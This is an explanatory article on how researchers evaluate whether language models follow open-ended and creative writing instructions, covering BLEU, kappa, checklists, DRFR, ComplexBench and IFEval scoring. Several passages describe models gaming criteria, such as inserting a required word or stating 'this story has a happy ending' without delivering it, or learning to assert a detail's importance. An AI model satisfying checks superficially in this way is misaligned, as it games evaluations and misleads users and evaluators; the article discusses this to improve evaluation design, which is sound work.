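# Evaluating whether language models follow instructions in open-ended and creative writing

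## What it means to follow an open-ended request

An open-ended request is one that many different texts can satisfy, such as a request for a poem about winter, a slogan or a bedtime story. Testing whether a language model handles such requests well is harder than testing whether it can do sums, because there is no single correct answer to check against.

A language model is a computer program trained on a large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. A prompt is the text that a person gives it to respond to. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that predicting text is different from obeying a prompt. They introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that they trained further on examples and rankings from about 40 hired labellers. Open-ended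 writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in their data, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a model to sort a filtered set of real queries to GPT-4 and counted 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 with a single valid answer.

### Task and constraints

In the request "write an eight-line poem about winter without naming it", the task is what the text should be, a poem about winter. The constraints are the stated conditions on the text, which include having eight lines and not using the word "winter". Compliance is the degree to which an output meets the constraints.

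The requester wants faithfulness to instructions, which means doing the task as they meant it while complying with the constraints. Compliance alone is easy. For example, any eight lines about a bicycle comply with a request for that length and subject. Researchers also use "faithfulness" in a different sense, for how closely a summary sticks to the article it summarises.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, divide a request into a core task *x* and a set of constraints *c*₁ to *c*ₖ. The usual test checks only whether the output satisfies every *c*, so they tested whether models still complete *x* when constraints are added. They took problems in mathematics, question answering and programming that a model had already solved, identified constraints that its successful answer happened to meet (its word count,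 for example), added five of these to the prompt and ran the model again. GPT-4.1-mini, which scores 90.9% on a widely used compliance test called IFEval, solved only 50.8% of the programming problems it had solved before, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 92.6% of its own. A high compliance score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will complete the task. Some of the loss is not due to the constraints, since the six models tested also failed between 2% and 7% of the mathematics problems they had previously solved when these were merely reworded at greater length. These tasks also have right answers, so the size of the effect may not be the same for poems.

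### Why there is no answer key

"What is 17 times 6?" has one right answer, and a program can compare a model's output with it. Researchers long tried to extend this method to prose by comparing the output with a reference, meaning an acceptable answer prepared beforehand. The best-known score of this kind is BLEU, which comes from machine translation:

BLEU = BP × exp( ¼ (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + log *p*₃ + log *p*₄) )

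Here *p*₁ is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, *p*₂ is the share of its two-word runs that do, and so on up to four-word runs. BP lowers the score of an output shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference line is "Snow lies deep on the silent field" and the model writes "The kettle fogs the window; nobody goes out". Either line would suit a poem about winter. They share only the word "the", so *p*₂ is zero, and the score is also zero unless the implementation corrects for such cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that with one reference, BLEU is often near zero even for high-quality open-ended text.

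Acceptable poems written to the same request can share few words, even when they come from the same model. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 models write 1.1 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. For pairs of poems by the same model, in the same form and on the same subject, they divided the number of distinct content words found in both poems by the number found in either. The average overlap ranged from 8% for couplets to 16% for haiku. Matthews and Hamilton consider these poems far too alike (every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems), but an evaluator who used one of them as the reference would find that the others mostly failed to match it.

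Models converge on ideas even where their words differ. When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, the answers fell into two visible groups, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. A reference answer that mentioned a river would match many of them, but comparing answers to it would favor the common metaphor over a fresh one that answered the request just as well.

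In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had four people compare pairs of model outputs. They measured, for each type of request, how often various automatic methods picked the output that people preferred. One method simply chose the output that shared more words with a human-written answer.

| Type of request | Word overlap | Random choice | One person against the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
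| Questions answered from a given text | 70.3% | 41.1% | 71.9% |
| Generation ("Write a poem about tacos") | 58.0% | 54.9% | 66.3% |
| Brainstorming | 52.4% | 46.3% | 62.6% |

Scoring by word overlap works nearly as well as a human judge for questions answered from a given text, but it is only three points better than chance for generation. Similarly, *UNION* (2020) reported that, for stories, scores based on a reference tracked human judgement less closely than a score that didn't use one, and that BLEU was especially weak.

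References can still help predict which outputs people prefer. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave BLEU five references written by language models and found that it picked the output people preferred 74.2% of the time on about 900 general chat requests, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer output. The result depends on good references, and using a single reference from a very small model lowered the figure to 60.9%. Chang and colleagues attribute the success to factual content and formatting, and acknowledge that creative writing often lacks a single right answer. Preference also differs from compliance. If a request forbids the word "winter", an output that copies a reference poem word for word but adds "winter" will break the rule and still get an excellent BLEU score.

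A reference answer can still help as an illustration. In the *HREF* experiment, a model chose between two outputs. Showing it the human-written answer raised its agreement with people from 64.1% to 70.3% on generation tasks, but lowered it slightly on brainstorming.

### Four questions about one output

Without an answer key, an evaluator has to judge the output by its properties. It helps to ask separately whether the output obeys the stated constraints, does the task as meant, makes claims that are true or supported by the material supplied, and is good. Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers record all four. The labellers marked yes or no for satisfying a constraint, failing to follow the correct instruction, and hallucination (roughly, made-up content presented as fact), and rated overall quality from 1 to 7.

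Any combination of answers is possible. Suppose the request is "For a travel guide, describe winter in Norway in one sentence without using the word 'winter'".

| Output | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| "Norway has a long coastline and shares a border with Sweden." | Constraints | Task: it says nothing about the season |
| "Winter brings deep snow to Norway's mountains and very short days to its towns." | Task | Constraints: it uses the forbidden word |
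| "In January it is cold in Norway, and in February it is also cold." | Truth | Quality: no guide would print it |
| "All January the sun circles above Tromsø without setting, and the snow turns gold at midnight." | Quality | Truth: in midwinter the sun there does not rise |

An evaluator who records only an overall score can't tell whether a model failed to follow the instructions or wrote badly, and these failures need different remedies. A model can follow instructions well and still write poorly. *PoeTone* (2025) tested models on Songci, classical Chinese lyrics written to fixed patterns. Among the freely downloadable models, Qwen3-32B followed the formal rules best, at 68.55%, but ranked among the lowest for poetic quality.

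Two of the questions need care. The question about truth matters for a travel guide, but an imaginary snowfall in a poem deceives nobody, so the evaluator must decide whether that question applies. "As meant" refers to what the requester intended. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their labellers had not written the prompts and could only infer the intention from the wording, so a labeller and a user might read the same request differently.

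### Programs, judges and human readers

A program check is a short piece of code that tests whether a response meets a constraint. It suits anything that can be counted or looked up, such as the number of lines or the presence of a forbidden word. It takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. But it tests exactly what its author coded, which may not be what the requester meant.

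Code of this sort cannot determine whether a poem is about winter or has a mournful tone. Evaluators often use a judge for this, a second language model that they ask to decide whether an output meets a criterion (a separate question, usually answered yes or no) or how good the output is. When Qi and colleagues extracted constraints from finished answers, they used scripts for length and keywords and a language model for method, style and structure. A judge can process thousands of poems in an afternoon, but it may favour the same qualities and miss the same faults as the models it assesses. *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) compared model scores with expert review and found that models with similar training data converged on the same inaccurate standards of poetic quality.

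Human readers are the most natural authority on whether a poem works and whether it does what a person would have meant by the request. They also normally supply the gold labels, which researchers treat as correct when they test a judge. But human readers are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 opinions on each item and found that opinion often split widely on open-ended queries, because several answers could be good in different ways. Averaging the opinions would hide this real difference of taste. Model judges also matched human ratings less well on the items where opinion split.

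### Agreement and chance

If readers supply the gold labels, we need to know how much they agree, and raw percentages of agreement are misleading. Suppose two readers each check the same 100 poems for whether the poem is about winter, and each says yes to 90. If they answered at random at those rates, they would on average both say yes to 81 poems (0.9 × 0.9) and both say no to 1 (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82 of the 100 without reading any.

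Kappa subtracts this chance agreement. It divides the agreement above chance by the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

If the two readers agree on 90 of the poems, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Both readers accept 85 poems, both reject 5, and they split on the other 10. Kappa describes this more fairly than the 90% figure because the readers agree on only 5 of the 15 poems that at least one of them rejects. If each reader had said yes half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. One popular scale calls anything from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but its cut-offs rest on opinion, and a kappa means little unless we also know how often the readers said yes.

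### An early test: CoPoet

Most of these difficulties were already visible in *Help me write a poem* (Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and He, 2022), which presented CoPoet, a system that suggested lines of verse in response to written instructions. Chakrabarty et al. created 873,574 training pairs by taking existing lines of poetry and using rules to generate an instruction that each line satisfied. For example, they paired a line ending in "glory" with a request for a poetic sentence ending in "glory".

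They tested the model on 242 instructions, 78 of which combined two requirements in ways the training data had not, such as a line that starts with "Maybe" and ends in "void". They considered BLEU unsuitable and wrote programs to check the outputs instead. A rhyme counted if a pronouncing dictionary confirmed it, and a haiku passed if it had 15 to 19 syllables and contained the subject word. A line "about" something passed if it contained the word. That last rule is the reverse of the winter request, because it would reject a poem that evoked the season perfectly without naming it but accept a line that mentioned winter in passing.

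Because they did not fully trust these checks, Chakrabarty and colleagues also asked crowd workers, with three answering each question. By majority vote, the workers judged that CoPoet's model succeeded on the combined instructions 77.6% of the time and InstructGPT 55.2%. On familiar types of instruction with unfamiliar subjects, the program checks passed 35.8% of the CoPoet model's lines, while the workers passed 92.5%. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the program figure is an average over five attempts, while the workers saw one line chosen from five with the help of the same program checks. If each attempt had an independent 35.8% chance of passing, at least one of five would pass 89% of the time, so selection could explain nearly all of the difference.

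Agreement among the workers was modest. All three gave the same answer on compliance 52.2% of the time, and chose the same line as more creative 37.3% of the time. Three people who each said yes at random to 80% of lines would be unanimous about 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52), and three who chose between two lines by coin flip would be unanimous 25% of the time. Kappa can't be calculated without each worker's rate of yes answers, but neither figure gives much reason to trust any single verdict.

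InstructGPT failed to combine two requirements when asked for a verse that contains "soul" and ends with "yellow". It wrote "My soul is as yellow as the sun on a summer day", which includes both words but puts "yellow" in the wrong place. Newer models still have trouble with position. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models on 36 constraints and found that, as more constraints were added to a prompt, compliance with constraints on structure and order fell about twice as fast as compliance with constraints on word choice.

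## Turning a request into criteria

Evaluators must decide what a request requires before they can check an output. They usually write these requirements as yes/no criteria. The criteria for one request form a checklist, which many papers call a rubric.

To write a checklist, an evaluator extracts the explicit requirements, splits them until each can fail on its own, and marks any that depend on others. The evaluator then decides what the request implies, and settles ambiguous cases before seeing any output.

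### Extracting and splitting the requirements

Extraction means listing only what the request states. *XIFBench* (2025), a test of instruction following in several languages, used GPT-4o for this, prompting it to write indivisible yes/no questions "strictly derived from the given instruction without inference".

Splitting is necessary because a compound question has no clear answer when an output does half of what it asks. Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *InFoBench*, wrote 2,250 questions for 500 instructions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each beginning with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. Their checklist for it has eight questions:

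1. Does the text include hotel reviews?
2. Are there exactly ten, from ten different customers?
3. Is each review one sentence long?
4. Are five positive and five negative?
5. Does each begin with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number?
6. Does a summary follow the reviews?
7. Is the summary two sentences long?
8. Does it capture the overall sentiment and key points?

A simple way to test a question is to imagine an output that satisfies only part of it. Question 2 does badly on this test because ten reviews by one customer and nine reviews by nine customers both get a "no", but for different reasons. The question stayed in its checklist even though a second expert reviewed each checklist and both experts had to agree that the questions were indivisible and clear.

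### The ratio of criteria met

Qin and colleagues score a model with the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, or DRFR:

DRFR = (Σᵢ Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢ *m*ᵢ)

Here *m*ᵢ is the number of criteria for instruction *i*, and *r*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the output meets criterion *j* of that instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio is therefore the share of all criteria that were met. There is no partial credit, so if one of the ten hotel reviews runs to two sentences, the answer to question 3 is "no".

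Because the formula pools criteria across instructions, requests with more criteria count for more. Suppose a model meets all three criteria of a short request and four of the eight for the hotel reviews. Its DRFR is 7/11, or 64%, but its average score across the two requests is 75%. The formula also weights every criterion equally, so a missing "CUSTOMER" label lowers the score as much as a summary that misrepresents the reviews. *TOWER* (2024) describes an alternative in which a language model derives a tree from the instruction's structure, and the tree determines the weights of the same questions.

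Separate questions seem to help people agree. Three experts rated five models' outputs for 50 of the instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then by answering the questions. Qin and colleagues converted both ratings into wins, losses and ties between pairs of models. Agreement (kappa) was 0.28 for the overall scores and 0.53 for the questions. They put the overall score first so that the questions couldn't influence it, but the experts therefore already knew the outputs when they answered the questions, which may explain some of the gain.

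### Criteria that depend on one another

DRFR treats criteria as independent, but often they aren't. A model that writes the hotel reviews but forgets the summary fails questions 6, 7 and 8, so one omission loses three of the eight points. Prohibitions can inflate the score instead, because an output can satisfy them by doing nothing, as a blank page satisfies a ban on certain words.

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, built a test called ComplexBench around these dependencies. Its 1,150 instructions combine constraints in several ways:

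- In an "And" combination, all the constraints apply at once, as in a summary that must use bullet points and stay within 100 words.
- In a "Chain", the model completes tasks in order. It might give the year of the *Mona Lisa*, then the background to the painting, then its impact.
- In a "Selection", a condition determines which constraints apply. The model might have to describe a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't.

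Instructions can also nest these combinations. The *Mona Lisa* shows no animal, so a description of it in English fails the last example however well it reads. A flat checklist that asked both "Is it in English?" and "Is it in Chinese?" would not work here, because a normal answer would always fail one of the questions. Wen and colleagues wrote a yes/no question for each constraint and each combination, and aggregated the answers according to how they depend on one another instead of averaging them.

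They also sampled 300 everyday and 300 professional instructions from a chat service with more than a million daily users. The everyday instructions combined constraints in fairly simple ways, while the professional ones included conditions and nesting. In a short creative request, the most important dependency is usually that the constraints depend on the task.

### A checklist for the winter poem

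Take the request "Write an eight-line poem about winter without naming it." It yields four criteria.

| | Criterion | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the output a poem? | – |
| 2 | Is it about winter? | 1 |
| 3 | Does it have exactly eight lines? | 1 |
| 4 | Does it avoid naming winter? | 1 and 2 |

If we ignore the last column, an eight-line poem about a bicycle meets three of the four criteria, and a blank page meets one. If criterion 4 counts only when the output is a poem about winter, the bicycle poem scores two and the blank page zero, which is closer to how the requester would judge them.

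The next step is to decide what the request implies. Almost anyone who wrote the request in English would reject a poem in Finnish, so "Is the poem in English?" is a reasonable criterion to add. "Does it rhyme?" would be too strict, because many people would be happy with a poem that doesn't. To test a possible criterion, an evaluator can ask whether nearly everyone making the request would say that a poem that fails it isn't what they asked for, or whether some would merely have preferred a different poem.

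Then there is the phrase "naming it", which is less clear than it looks.

| Disputed case | Reason to allow it | Reason to count it as naming |
|---|---|---|
| "Wintry" in a line | It is a different word, and it describes something other than the season | It is the same name in adjective form |
| "Winter" in the title | The request could refer only to the lines | Readers see the title first, so the poem has nothing left to evoke |
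| "Hiver", the French word | An English request most obviously rules out the English word | It is still the season's name, and many readers know it |
| First letters that spell WINTER | No word in the poem is "winter", and many readers won't notice | The poet has deliberately written out the name |
| "December" | It names a month, and in Australia that month falls in summer | For a northern reader it gives the season away |

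The following poem includes all of these in some form:

> *Hiver*
>
> We scrape the windscreen with a library card.  
> In the porch the boots have stiffened where they stood.  
> No one has moved the garden chairs since autumn.  
> The wintry sun is gone by four o'clock.  
> Even the dog comes back before we call her.  
> Radiators knock. December's post,  
> two bills and a seed list, dampens on the mat,  
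> and someone has drawn a face on the kitchen glass.

A lenient reading rules out only the English word "winter". That word appears in neither the title nor the lines, so the poem meets all four criteria and scores 100%. A strict reading rules out the name in any form and anything that stands in for it. The poem then fails criterion 4 because of its title, "wintry", "December" and the first letters of its first six lines, and it scores 75%. A strict evaluator who treats the title as part of the poem must also decide whether it counts as a line, because counting it would give the poem nine lines.

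The score also depends on how finely the evaluator splits the checklist. If the strict evaluator replaces criterion 4 with five criteria, one for each disputed case, the same poem, interpreted the same way, now meets three of eight criteria, or 38%. It loses two points for its title, one because it is a title and one because it is a translation. To avoid this, the evaluator can keep one criterion for each condition and list the disputed cases beneath it as rulings.

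The requester presumably wants the poem to evoke the season instead of labelling it. That is a reason to rule out "wintry", the title and the translation. It is also a reason to allow "December", because a ban on every word that points to winter would also exclude snow, frost and early dusk, and the poem still has to be about winter. Reasonable evaluators could disagree about the acrostic, which takes some skill and may escape notice but does spell the season's name.

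Evaluators should decide how to interpret a request before they read any outputs. If the request is for a poem that doesn't mention winter, an evaluator who has just enjoyed a poem containing "wintry" will be tempted to allow the word, and may be less generous to the next model's clumsier poem. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) write each checklist from the request alone, before any model has answered it, so that every output faces the same criteria. Some outputs will still raise cases nobody foresaw, such as "the season after autumn". The evaluator then has to make a new ruling and apply it to the outputs already checked.

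### Vague words and impossible requests

Some words in a request are hard to turn into criteria. Qin and colleagues give the example of a request for a questionnaire to "help" hotel guests write reviews, where people find it hard to agree on what counts as helpful. "Moving" is even harder, because two attentive readers can disagree about whether a poem is moving.

The usual remedy for a vague word is to replace it with something observable. Weng and colleagues tell the model that writes their checklists to avoid criteria such as "overall moving" and to turn any question of style into concrete features. For a poem about a dead father, an evaluator might ask whether it shows something the speaker can no longer do with him. People will probably agree more often on the answer, but this question is narrower than whether the poem is moving. An evaluator who relies on it could pass a poem that moves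 no one or fail one that readers find deeply moving.

"In the style of Emily Dickinson" raises the same difficulty. Dashes, capitalised nouns and hymn-like metre are easy to list, but a poor pastiche can contain them all. Many readers value Dickinson for her compressed and surprising thought, which is much harder to put into a yes/no question. An evaluator can include both kinds of criterion and accept lower agreement on the second.

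No output can fully satisfy a contradictory request such as "write a haiku in eight lines", because a haiku conventionally has three, so a score below 100% isn't evidence that the model follows instructions poorly. Test designers can exclude such requests. ComplexBench's annotators, for example, checked one another's instructions until each had at least one reasonable answer. But real users do write contradictory requests, and a test that excludes them can't measure how a model responds to them. Designers can instead decide in advance what a good response would do, such as point out the conflict and write either an ordinary haiku or an eight-line poem in a similar spirit. Weng and colleagues' instructions allow criteria for handling self-contradictory input, but specify only that the model should handle it "robustly".

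A criterion can also match the wording of a request but miss its purpose. Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *UNSPECIFIC*, imagine a user who asks for a happy ending and a model that adds the sentence "this story has a happy ending". If the criterion is "Does the story state that it ends happily?", the output passes. The question "Do events turn out well for the main characters?" is closer to what the user wanted.

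### Do unstated preferences count?

Evaluators disagree about how far to go beyond what the request states. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stay close to the request. They were testing a way to make a model's answers more varied, and they asked a judge whether each answer was valid so that bad answers wouldn't inflate the measured variety. They told the judge to treat stated constraints as binding, so a request for exactly three slogans means exactly three, but also that "Unstated preferences are not constraints." If a user asks for a slogan and gets several good ones, the answer is valid, and the judge must not penalise length, style or tone that the user didn't forbid.

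It makes sense to judge a response only on the conditions stated in the request, because a model can't comply with a condition that nobody gave it, and an evaluator who guesses at unstated wishes may be enforcing their own taste. This restriction matters even more when researchers are measuring variety, because a judge that marks down every unexpected tone would discard the unusual answers they are looking for.

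The opposing argument is that people leave out most of what they want. A parent who asks for a bedtime story doesn't think to rule out a graphic murder. Stated conditions also stop distinguishing between models once most models meet them. Weng and colleagues therefore ask for criteria that can distinguish between acceptable outputs, and they allow minor criteria that go moderately beyond the basic request. Their checklists for stories might include whether the ending responds to something set up earlier, even if the user didn't mention endings.

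The two positions are closer than they seem. Geng and colleagues' overall standard is whether a reasonable user would be happy to accept the answer, so some unstated purposes still count. Their judge must also reject an invented example when the user asks for a real one, and an answer too incomplete to use, even if the user didn't spell out either condition. They apply this standard only to general chat requests, and score the quality of creative writing with a separate list that includes imagery and nuanced characters.

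Much of the disagreement comes from using the scores for different purposes. If a low score is meant to show that the model didn't follow instructions, the checklist should contain only what the request states and what nearly every requester would take for granted. If the score is for choosing or training a model whose writing people will like, the checklist also needs to cover the request's unstated purposes. An evaluator who needs both scores can report them separately.

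### Criteria that copying can meet

Suppose a user asks for a story that includes a kettle, and the criterion is "Does the story mention a kettle?" A model can pass by putting the word "kettle" in any sentence, because the criterion repeats the prompt's wording and tests only whether an element is present. A model can pass a long list of such criteria by pasting the prompt's phrases together.

Sharma and colleagues studied this problem in lists of 39 constraints. Researchers often create long lists by giving a model an existing article and asking what constraints it satisfies. This guarantees that the constraints are compatible, since the article meets them all, but it also transfers details from the article into the prompt. One constraint, from a report on student protests, required the writer to identify the Alaska Association of Student Government as the organiser, which a model could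 do by simply repeating the name.

They made three changes. First, a model wrote constraints that two similar articles both satisfied, which removed most details peculiar to one of them. The constraint about the organiser became a request to describe how the protests were organised, including the role of student government or community groups. Second, GPT-4.1 Mini wrote an article from the main task alone, then replaced any constraint that this article met. These made up 53% of the two-article constraints for news and 61% for stories. Third, a judge checked each constraint against both the full output and a summary a quarter as long. The summary should still meet a constraint that shaped the whole article, but not one that the model satisfied only in a passing detail.

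For news articles, the models met these percentages of the constraints:

| Source of the constraints | GPT-5 Mini, full text | GPT-5 Mini, summary | Llama-3 8B, full text | Llama-3 8B, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article | 89.7% | 48.4% | 50.7% | 15.2% |
| One article, easy constraints replaced | 77.5% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 9.4% |
| Two articles | 95.1% | 65.7% | 57.9% | 27.7% |
| Two articles, easy constraints replaced | 78.2% | 46.5% | 38.1% | 10.6% |

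GPT-5 Mini's fall from 89.7% to 78.2%, which Sharma and colleagues emphasise, shows that many of the original constraints were trivial. It isn't in itself evidence of copying, because replacing easy constraints produces almost the same fall when the constraints come from one article, and using two articles without the replacement makes the task easier. Using two articles has a clearer benefit in GPT-5 Mini's summaries, where compliance is 46.5% instead of 35.5%.

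The constraints also became more natural. Two annotators compared them with human-written constraints for the same tasks. They preferred the human-written ones by 59% to 36% when the model had worked from one article, but preferred the model's by 48% to 41% when it had used the full method. The annotators agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.31.

A larger comparison of nine models included stories. After the easy two-article constraints were replaced, Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 91.7% and GPT-5 Mini 95.1%, so the two would score about equally on an ordinary checklist. In the summaries, the figures were 44.4% and 69.9%. Across all nine models, 28.4% of the constraints met in news articles were still met in the summaries, compared with 63.1% for blog posts. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is because news contains more facts, which writers naturally put in details.

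Part of the loss comes from length rather than superficial compliance, because a short text has less room for 39 constraints. GPT-5 Mini's full-length news articles met 80.8% of the two-article constraints, and summaries of them met 38.5%. When the model wrote 125-word articles directly, they met 41.5%, so length could explain nearly all of the drop. For Llama-3 8B, full-length stories met 49.5%, stories written short from the start met 42.5%, and summaries met 27.8%, so length explains only about a third of the drop.

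The summary test also makes more sense for some constraints, such as a happy ending or a theme of forgiveness, than for others. If a user asks for a kettle somewhere in the story, one mention is full compliance, even if a summary would omit it. The test would work badly for most poems, because much of their effect depends on details.

### Asking what an element does

To address this, Weng and colleagues' instructions for creative tasks require at least half of the criteria to go beyond whether an element is present and assess relationships, function, progression, continuity and payoff. Such criteria can cover whether anything changes for the characters after a turning point, whether a piece of dialogue or description advances the story, and whether the ending resolves an earlier tension. For the kettle, "Does the story mention a kettle?" might become "Does the kettle affect what a character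 does or learns?"

A model can't meet that criterion just by repeating a word. However, the criterion adds a requirement the user didn't state, which conflicts with the principle that unstated preferences are not constraints. It also favours writing with progression or a payoff, and a reader could reasonably prefer a winter poem of eight still images that has neither. Such criteria fit best when the user requests a story, or when the evaluator is measuring quality as well as compliance.

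The scoring is also softer than DRFR. The judge answers "yes", "part" or "no", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0, and each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3:

checklist score = (Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ) / (Σᵢ *w*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i* and *v*ᵢ is the value of the judge's answer. If nine of ten hotel reviews were one sentence long, the judge could answer "part" and give half credit, whereas the response would get no credit under DRFR.

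Weng and colleagues tested this score on RewardBench v2, which measures how well a scoring method identifies the better of several outputs. The checklists alone scored 77.0, compared with 80.0 when the same judge gave one overall score. Combining the two raised the result to 84.7. Weng and colleagues suggest that separate criteria miss how the parts of an output work together.

Training on checklist scores improved writing more than training on overall scores. It raised a small model's score on the WritingBench test from 50.4 to 57.9, compared with 53.2 for training on overall scores. These results support detailed checklists in general, but they don't show that questions about function and progression work better than questions about presence, because Weng and colleagues did not systematically compare different ways of writing criteria. A model trained on questions about function and progression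 might also learn to state that the kettle is important without giving it a meaningful role.

### Errors in checklists written by models

Writing thousands of checklists by hand is expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models write them. This is also an open-ended instruction, and the models can fail to follow it. *XIFBench* reports that constraints written by GPT-4o sometimes combined several requirements. Sharma and colleagues told GPT-4.1 Mini to avoid proper nouns, but it still wrote constraints that named the Alaska student association and WordPress.

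Other criteria are unclear on their own. The example in Sharma and colleagues' prompt includes the constraint "Emphasize reducing environmental distractions in that space." A judge who sees only this sentence can't tell which space it refers to. Sharma and colleagues warn that replacing easy constraints may have left a few that contradict each other.

The most damaging error for the winter poem would be to turn its subject into a required keyword. A model given "write a poem about winter" may produce the criterion "Does the poem contain the word 'winter'?", and every output that follows the full request would fail it. In the prompt that extracts constraints for program checks, Weng and colleagues warn that a request to discuss or describe something doesn't mean the exact term has to appear.

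The model that writes the checklists affects the score. When Weng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the freely downloadable Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as the checklist writer and kept the same judge, the checklist score on RewardBench v2 fell from 77.0 to 75.0. In the category for questions with several equally good answers, it fell from 91.8 to 80.9. Their prompt may explain part of the gap, because they had developed it around GPT-5's outputs. Adding the overall score and program checks reduced the difference to 0.6 points, so these measures can compensate for a weak checklist but also make its weakness harder to notice.

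An evaluator can catch many of these errors by trying the checklist on a few outputs that should clearly pass or fail. For the winter request, these might be a good poem that never uses the word, a blank page, and eight lines about a bicycle. If the good poem fails or the blank page earns any credit, the checklist needs revising.

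## Constraints that a program can check

A few lines of code can check some criteria without a human or model judge. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built the IFEval test entirely from such constraints to avoid the cost of human raters and the errors of model judges.

### How IFEval works

IFEval has 25 types of constraint in nine groups, including keywords, length, language, format and punctuation. In one prompt, the model has to write a fairy tale about a princess and a dragon that uses the word "replied" at least twice. In another, it has to write a rap without the words "Yo", "check" or "peace".

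Each type of constraint has its own function, which takes the response and the settings for that prompt (here the word "replied", "at least" and the number two) and returns yes or no. These functions don't check the rest of the request, so a fairy tale that leaves out the requested dragon can still get full marks.

Zhou and colleagues attached one to three random constraints to requests such as "write an essay". They used a language model to remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs and fewer than 20 words, and to reword the remaining prompts, because a model might otherwise do well only by recognising a stock phrasing. They then checked and edited every prompt by hand. The finished test has 541 prompts.

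### Counting prompts or counting constraints

There are two ways to turn the yes/no results into a score:

prompt-level accuracy = prompts with every constraint met / all prompts

constraint-level accuracy = constraints met / all constraints

Suppose a model meets two of the three constraints in one prompt and the only constraint in another. It fully complied with one of the two prompts, so its prompt-level accuracy is 50%. It met three of the four constraints, so its constraint-level accuracy is 75%.

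When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts (prompt-level accuracy) and met 83.6% of constraints overall (constraint-level accuracy). A smaller model, PaLM 2 S, scored 43.1% and 55.8%. Prompt-level accuracy is usually lower because missing one constraint fails the whole prompt. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each constraint would meet all three constraints in a prompt only 73% of the time (0.9³).

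Prompt-level accuracy better reflects a user's experience, since someone who sets three conditions normally wants all three met. Constraint-level accuracy is more useful for diagnosis because an evaluator can break it down by constraint type and find, for instance, that a model handles keywords well but length badly.

### Strict and loose scoring

Suppose a user asks for an eight-line poem about winter that doesn't use the word "winter". A model replies "Here is your poem about winter:" and then writes eight good lines without the word. IFEval doesn't count lines, but if we added a function that did, the code would find nine lines, one of which contains "winter", and the response would fail both constraints. Most people would treat the opening line as separate from the poem and pass the response.

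The result above is the strict score, which applies the code to the response exactly as the model wrote it. For the loose score, Zhou and colleagues also run the code on edited versions of the response. There are three possible edits: removing the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, removing the first line, and removing the last line. Using none, one, two or all three of them gives eight versions. The response meets a constraint loosely if at least one version meets it strictly:

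loose(response, constraint) = 1 if strict(versionₜ, constraint) = 1 for any *t* from 1 to 8

Without its first line, the response has eight lines and no "winter", so it passes both constraints.

However, loose scoring also passes some responses that should fail. Suppose another model writes eight lines with no introduction, and the first is "Winter comes in under the door". The unedited version has the right number of lines, and the version without its first line avoids the forbidden word. Each constraint passes on some version, so the prompt counts as fully met, even though no single version meets both. Zhou and colleagues similarly warn that an overlong response might meet a word limit once the code removes a line, and they present the loose score as a complement to the strict one. Loose scoring raised GPT-4's prompt-level accuracy only slightly, from 76.9% to 79.3%.

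### Where the code goes wrong

Removing a line or some asterisks can't correct every mistake. A program that counts words, for example, needs an exact definition of a word, and everyday usage doesn't supply one. "The wintry sun is gone by four o'clock" has eight words if the program splits it at spaces, but nine if it treats every unbroken run of letters as a word, because the apostrophe divides "o'clock". Sentences are harder to define. A program that ends a sentence at each full stop finds four in "We met Dr. Frost at 4 p.m. He was late." and none in a poem without punctuation.

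Variants of a forbidden word cause a different problem, so testing for them takes more than exact matching. If the program looks for "winter" as a whole word, it misses "winters" and "midwinter". If it looks for those letters anywhere, it catches both but also rejects a story with a character named Mrs Winterbourne, and it still misses "wintry".

A check for a forbidden word can also fail a response that only mentions the word. A model might write a poem without the word "winter", then end its reply with "I have avoided the word 'winter' throughout". Strict scoring fails this response. Loose scoring passes it if the note takes up only the last line, but not if it runs over two lines.

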